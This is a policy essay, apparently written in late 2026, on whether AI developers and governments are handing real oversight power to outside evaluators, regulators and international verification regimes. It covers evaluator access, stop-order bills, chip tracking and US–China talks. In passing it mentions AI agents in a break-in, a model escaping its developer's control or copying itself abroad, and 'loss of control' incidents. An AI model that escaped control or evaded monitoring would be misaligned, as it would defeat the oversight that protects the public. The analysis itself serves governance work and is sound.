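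Evaluators who need a company's invitation have a reason to be gentle with it. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face break-in and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The article also reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions.

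Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for the regulator, and the law gives them access even if the bank objects to their findings. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and don't have to report to any government. If they answered to a public agency, the agency could check a company's claims while a model was still in training and intervene before the company's staff began to rely on the model.

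### Testing by governments

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so the centre can examine what a company shows it but has no legal right to demand more.

In September 2026, Washington blocked early access to new models for Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic did not share its latest Mythos model with the institute and gave no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model,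 according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The US government reversed the policy in October after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against it. He said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. When asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

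A developer could make this access more secure by signing a contract that lets the institute test every model before it goes on sale in Britain. Parliament could go further and make the test a condition of sale. The US government might still forbid the test, but Britain could then block the sale. Neither measure would cover models that a company used only in its own offices in California, and those may be the most dangerous.

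### Consent to a stop order

A legislature can pass a law without a company's permission, but the company can lobby against the bill and later challenge orders in court. A developer passes on authority when it supports a law that could stop its own models and builds its systems so it can comply immediately. The government could then halt a model under that law instead of stretching a trade regulation, as it did to halt Fable 5 in June.

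Anthropic has written a bill of this kind and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI do not oblige evaluators to warn a government.

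The power to stop a model is much narrower. Officials could keep a model off the market or halt its use only if they foresaw more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards.

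A court makes it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes, and such punishment is a real danger after the events of June. The damage threshold is more troubling. Officials could act before the harm happened, but they would have to convince a judge that it was foreseeable, using evidence that the developer largely controls. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused damage or deaths on this scale. Amodei's essay might help the government's lawyers, because he estimated that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

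The list of risks also leaves out automated AI research. In an essay published in June, Amodei had named four areas for mandatory testing, including automated research that could accelerate the others, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Under the draft bill, a judge would probably have no grounds to stop a company whose models were rapidly improving themselves, unless officials could tie this to a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape.

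The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) criticizes it for doing so in exchange for federal powers that officials could hardly ever use. Amodei has since taken a different public position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. He set out five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A revised draft would show whether Anthropic intends to follow the essay.

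OpenAI accepted a different kind of restraint in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. OpenAI promised that the corporation's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to give the states advance notice of major changes to its governance.

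The states could bargain because OpenAI wanted something from them, but the power to stop a release went to a committee of OpenAI's parent. A state attorney general who disagreed with the committee could not simply order the model withdrawn. The states kept their ordinary power to sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. He did not need OpenAI's agreement to sue, though a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and may take years.

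### Staff, tools and computing

Knowledge and authority are of little use to an agency that cannot check what a company tells it. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for the American testing centre. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company would therefore spend an average of at least $200 million a year, which is at least 20 times the centre's funding even if it received $10 million annually.

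The Hugging Face inquiry shows the limits of a small team. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had six days on site to examine how a swarm of agents had behaved. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). A public agency with 50 engineers and its own computers could rerun a developer's tests, try new ones and read far more of the records itself.

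Developers could quickly give an agency their testing software outright, train its engineers and lend it experienced staff. For computing, they would do better to give money or machines than free credits on their own servers, which they could cancel during a dispute. Borrowed staff may expect to return to the company they are checking, so the agency should pay them while they work for it and keep them off cases involving their employer.

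### The standards body and the White House accord

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most capable models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that regulates brokers. Under the plan, as TechCentral describes it, technical experts, most of them independent, would sit on the board alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory for any frontier model on the American market. Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026.

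OpenAI confirmed in September that it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then planned to proceed without the government and tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were undecided. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

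Without government oversight, the proposal is less like FINRA than the shared model suggests. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels can therefore lose its business, whereas an AI company that left a purely private authority might lose only some goodwill. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, told TechCentral that voluntary compliance makes an outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

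The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, is weaker still. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Companies agree to adopt internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee. According to Görgen, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as a reason for admitting its four assessors.

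### The charge of capture

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

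His suspicion could be right even if no one is lying about the danger. The leading companies know the most about AI, so officials ask them how to test it. The companies naturally suggest tests that suit their own models and precautions they already take. A company with billions in revenue can afford an audit or a month's delay more easily than a smaller rival. If the leaders also agree on how fast to develop, each can keep its place with less fear of the others. Competition law normally forbids such agreements, but Amodei wants the government to permit some. Officials who depend on the same companies for evidence are unlikely to notice when a safety rule mostly protects incumbents.

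Some recent events fit this account. Anthropic's draft would replace certain state laws with a federal power that is hard to use, and the three companies carried on with their standards body after the government dropped out. Other facts count against it. The framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because he competes with the companies he criticises. saanyaojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, adds that Amodei was already arguing for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, which is decent evidence that he is sincere but doesn't show that the rules would be fair to others.

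The companies' main reply is that nobody else can do the work. Hassabis wrote that attracting the best engineers and paying for large-scale testing would take substantial money, mostly from industry. He is right about the resources, at least in the short term. But a government can take a company's money without letting it choose the inspector. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, is funded mainly by fees from those banks, and its examiners still answer to the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. The shortage of expertise is a good argument for a levy and for borrowing engineers, but it doesn't entitle the companies to approve assessors or decide who receives the assessors' reports.

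### Telling a handover from self-regulation

An unfavourable report is the best test of an evaluator's independence. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish an awkward estimate of the company's acceleration in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public, but it also removed evidence that readers needed to check the estimate. The public could trust the published version more if a government agency had a right to the unredacted one.

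OpenAI's pilots will provide evidence fairly soon. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second, broader assessment early that year. OpenAI's claim to be building towards something stronger will look much more credible if it responds to critical first reports by widening the assessors' access. If it instead replaces a critical assessor with a friendlier one, the arrangement will look like self-regulation. Lobbying records will be just as useful, because a company that wants governments to have real authority should support a bill even after Congress has lowered the threshold for a stop order and left stricter state laws alone.

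The strongest evidence that leverage had passed to a government would be a company obeying a lawful order that it had opposed and could not escape by withdrawing its cooperation. None of the voluntary arrangements can produce that evidence, but the draft bill could if Congress passes it, so it scores best below despite its high threshold. The scores are judgements about the terms known by early December 2026.

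| Attempt | Acts without the giver's consent | Costly to take back | Staff, money and authority | Ready in time | Constrained by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Only in reputation | No authority | Yes | Has little power to abuse |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Only in reputation | No authority | Yes, for narrow work | Have little power to abuse |
| American government testing | Not by legal right | No | Little money, no right of access | Partly | Yes |
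| British government testing | No | No | No right of access | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill, if passed | Yes, through a judge | Yes | Authority, but money uncertain | Not yet law | Yes |
| OpenAI's promises to two states | Partly, through lawsuits | Partly | Authority to sue, not to halt a release | Yes | Yes |
| Standards Authority | No, as planned | Unknown | Money likely, authority undecided | Not launched | Not by government |
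| White House accord | No | No | None for any public body | No | Creates no power to constrain |

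## What governments can pass to international bodies

A government that wants an international body to restrain AI can start building what that body would need. It cannot hand over the power yet, because no existing body could use it. Seismologists did similar early work on nuclear testing when they began working out how to detect tests 20 years before the UN adopted a test ban.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would depend on four things that take years to prepare. Inspectors would need a count of the world's AI chips, or either side could train a model on chips nobody knew about. New chips would have to come from few enough factories for inspectors to keep the count up to date. Monitoring equipment would have to detect whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, so that people could keep using today's models. The two governments would also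 need a channel for urgent messages, because a false alarm could otherwise end the agreement.

### Barnett's five recommendations

Barnett's account of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI ends with five recommendations. Each would preserve something that would be hard to recreate through a later agreement, and none would stop anyone from training a model.

He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, at home and abroad, and to enforce export controls more strictly so that fewer disappear. He also wants them to encourage small buyers to rent computing power over the internet, so that the chips stay in large data centres that inspectors could visit. A treaty signed in 2030 could then start from a list of where the chips are. Without that list, each side would suspect the other of hiding chips, and neither could prove that it wasn't.

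Barnett would keep the supply chain narrow by stopping chip-making machines from reaching countries that would probably refuse inspection. Controls on finished chips may work against this aim. On 20 November President Trump said that if America did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese companies order few of the best Nvidia chips they can get under licence because they are trying to build their own, though he thinks they are many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A ban on chip sales could therefore leave inspectors with two supply chains to track. They could track both only if China admitted them to its factories.

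Barnett also wants governments to fund research on how to monitor chips, or to require chipmakers to do that research. If the monitoring tools are not ready when governments want a halt, governments can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. But this would stop people from using existing models, which would make the agreement far more expensive and harder to accept.

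The ability to halt development is of little use to a government that doesn't know when to halt it. Barnett would therefore make developers report their models' abilities, any incidents and their stocks of chips. He also suggests resident inspectors, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He concedes that tests often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to decide in advance what result should trigger a halt.

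His last recommendation is diplomacy, especially between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could begin by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and information about what their models can do. Each could use satellites to check part of the other's list of data centres. If the list proved accurate, each government would have some reason to believe the next one.

### Finding chips and checking their use

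A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a signal. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal over fibre needs at least 38 milliseconds to get from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

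Barnett would build location checks into the next generation of chips, and a chip that failed a check would stop working. Older chips are harder to check because their owners could refuse to install the necessary software. Someone might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the checks from a permitted place while the chip ran somewhere else.

A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is being used for. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas running one does not. A device on the cables between chips might therefore detect a large training run without reading the data. Barnett warns that new methods could make the two harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already does this somewhat, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

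Inspectors could also require a log of the chips' work and repeat random entries on their own machines. If 1% of the entries are false, repeating 300 gives inspectors a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one false entry. This check will not detect work on chips that the log leaves out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, because every check has gaps. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

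Suppose each layer misses a particular violation half the time. If the layers fail independently, all six miss it one time in 64. But the three hardware layers cannot detect anything at a site that inspectors don't know about, so a violation there goes undetected one time in eight. The count of chips therefore matters more than any single monitoring device.

Much of this remains unproven. Barnett says the monitoring tools must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by a state. Withstanding such attacks would be hard, because a government could take the chips apart in its own laboratories and spend years looking for a weakness. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could make this harder to do, but only at sites that inspectors can reach.

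### Capacity before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now but avoid heavy rules until they know what they need. They think that within ten years AI could transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof will start too late. But they also think nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, so detailed rules written now would probably be the wrong ones.

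Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because amending a law can take many months.

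Other recommendations include reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, model testing, better security for model weights and faster hiring. A reserve of private experts could advise officials in an emergency. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

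The plan is radical mainly in its budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on a measure that might help, even one with a 95% chance of being useless, because AI could matter so much. This reasoning works only for measures whose main downside is their cost. They accept that limit, since they count slower innovation as a serious downside.

A well-staffed, well-funded agency with no duty to act would pass some of the five tests of a lasting handover. It could be ready before a crisis, elected politicians would oversee it, and it could collect reports that companies would prefer to withhold. But it might see every warning and still do nothing, because a minister could always keep delaying. A later government could also cut the agency's budget much more easily than it could repeal a law.

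If-then commitments, which Winter and Bullock also recommend, would partly solve this problem. These are rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require officials to suspend a training run if tests showed that the model could do most of its developer's research. The law would place little burden on companies until then, and officials could not simply ignore the result.

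The plan leaves larger gaps for an international body. Winter and Bullock want governments to share information with close allies but not with rivals. The measures they list also do not include counting chips, so a government could adopt all of them and still have no chip inventory for inspectors to check.

### Commitment before capacity

Winter and Bullock say a treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future. Barnett and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They agree that the political will doesn't exist yet but think a halt is the only acceptable response to the danger.

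The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would lead an executive council to govern the agreement, and could use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who broke it.

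Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful operations per second, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Inspectors would have a long time to find a secret training run on one small cluster, unless better algorithms let it produce a dangerous model sooner.

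For that reason the draft also restricts research. By one estimate cited in its support, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make the limits on chips and training obsolete with little warning.

The draft is right that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because they can't reliably predict when one will appear or prove afterwards that it is gone. A government that spends five years building capacity may finish too late. But Winter and Bullock are right that capacity is useful in many more circumstances. Trained inspectors and good reports would help a government even if it never signed a treaty, and they would be needed to enforce any treaty it did sign.

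The two approaches differ less in their first steps. The draft also describes a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. Winter and Bullock argue that their own measures deserve support in the meantime from people who want stricter rules. A sensible combination would be to build the agencies, start counting chips and agree in advance what evidence would trigger stronger limits. Opponents of a halt could accept the first two steps without committing to the third.

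### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same terms but called the technology AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

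Most of what exists in writing is in those two announcements. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory and began copying itself abroad, Beijing could decide it had no duty to warn anyone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

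In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

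When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how anyone would monitor it. Trump also said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

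The understanding may still influence military planning, since commanders on both sides know what their presidents want. But a rival can't easily check whether the other side is following it. A person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has technically taken part in the decision, and only someone inside the command system would know how little thought they gave it.

By early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel was working or that the two governments had written down the military understanding. Their armed forces had made somewhat more progress on ordinary accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that defence officials had discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe military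 encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, and US administration officials disagreed about it.

The US and Chinese presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026). Agreeing on a definition of a serious incident and naming an office in each capital would be more useful than issuing another general statement. The offices should include engineers as well as diplomats. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the two countries' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

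The table applies the five tests to the two proposals, as if governments had adopted them, and to the channel as it stood in early December. Here, governments are the ones passing on leverage.

| Proposal or arrangement | Acts without the giver's consent | Costly to take back | Staff, money and authority | Ready in time | Constrained by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical Optionality | Nationally, to collect information | Laws yes, budgets no | Staff and money, but little power to stop a model | Yes, if work starts soon | Yes |
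| Draft halt agreement | Not against both Washington and Beijing | Partly, through sanctions | Yes, on paper | No, without political will | Partly |
| US–China incident channel | No | No | None announced | No sign that it works | Has little power to abuse |

### What a government would risk

The draft would give up America's lead in AI on the grounds that a race is more dangerous. This argument will persuade only people who already think a catastrophe is fairly likely. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the danger, because research would continue in authoritarian states. Their objection is weaker against a verified agreement that also binds China than against a halt by democracies alone.

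Preparation gives away much less. The US government already has a reason to count chips, which is to stop smuggling, and The Standard reports that bipartisan bills to track them are advancing in Congress. The government could keep its records private until it had an agreement worth exchanging them for.

Inspections could also expose secrets. The American-Soviet START treaty of 1991 dealt with a similar problem by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while allowing the host to cover them to hide their design. AI inspectors could likewise count chips and measure a data centre's power use without seeing model weights. Barnett adds that satellite images, studies of power supplies and purchase records could reduce the need to enter sensitive sites.

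The comparison with START has limits. Inspectors could learn much of what they needed to know by counting warheads, but counting chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. According to the draft, inspectors would probably need continuing physical access to the chips at first, which would bring them much closer to a developer's secrets. A state can also withdraw its consent. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor treaty, in 2023.

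The objection about domestic control is harder to answer. If chips stop working when their location cannot be verified, whoever runs the system could switch off a critic's computers or a foreign customer's data centre. A government could also use a register of AI researchers to intimidate them. The draft argues that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. It proposes shared international control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. These would work best in countries with independent courts and a free press, which China lacks.

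Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan because of this danger. They prefer measures that help a government protect people without making it equally able to threaten them. A list of large data centres meets that standard fairly well, but a remote off-switch does not. Governments could begin with checks that only report where chips are, and require a court order before anyone disables a chip.

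The limit of 16 chips would at first spare households and most small businesses. But after about two and a half years, one H100 will be able to do what 16 can do now, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites. The draft says it would be morally undesirable to end up monitoring people's home computers, and gives this as one reason to restrict research as well.
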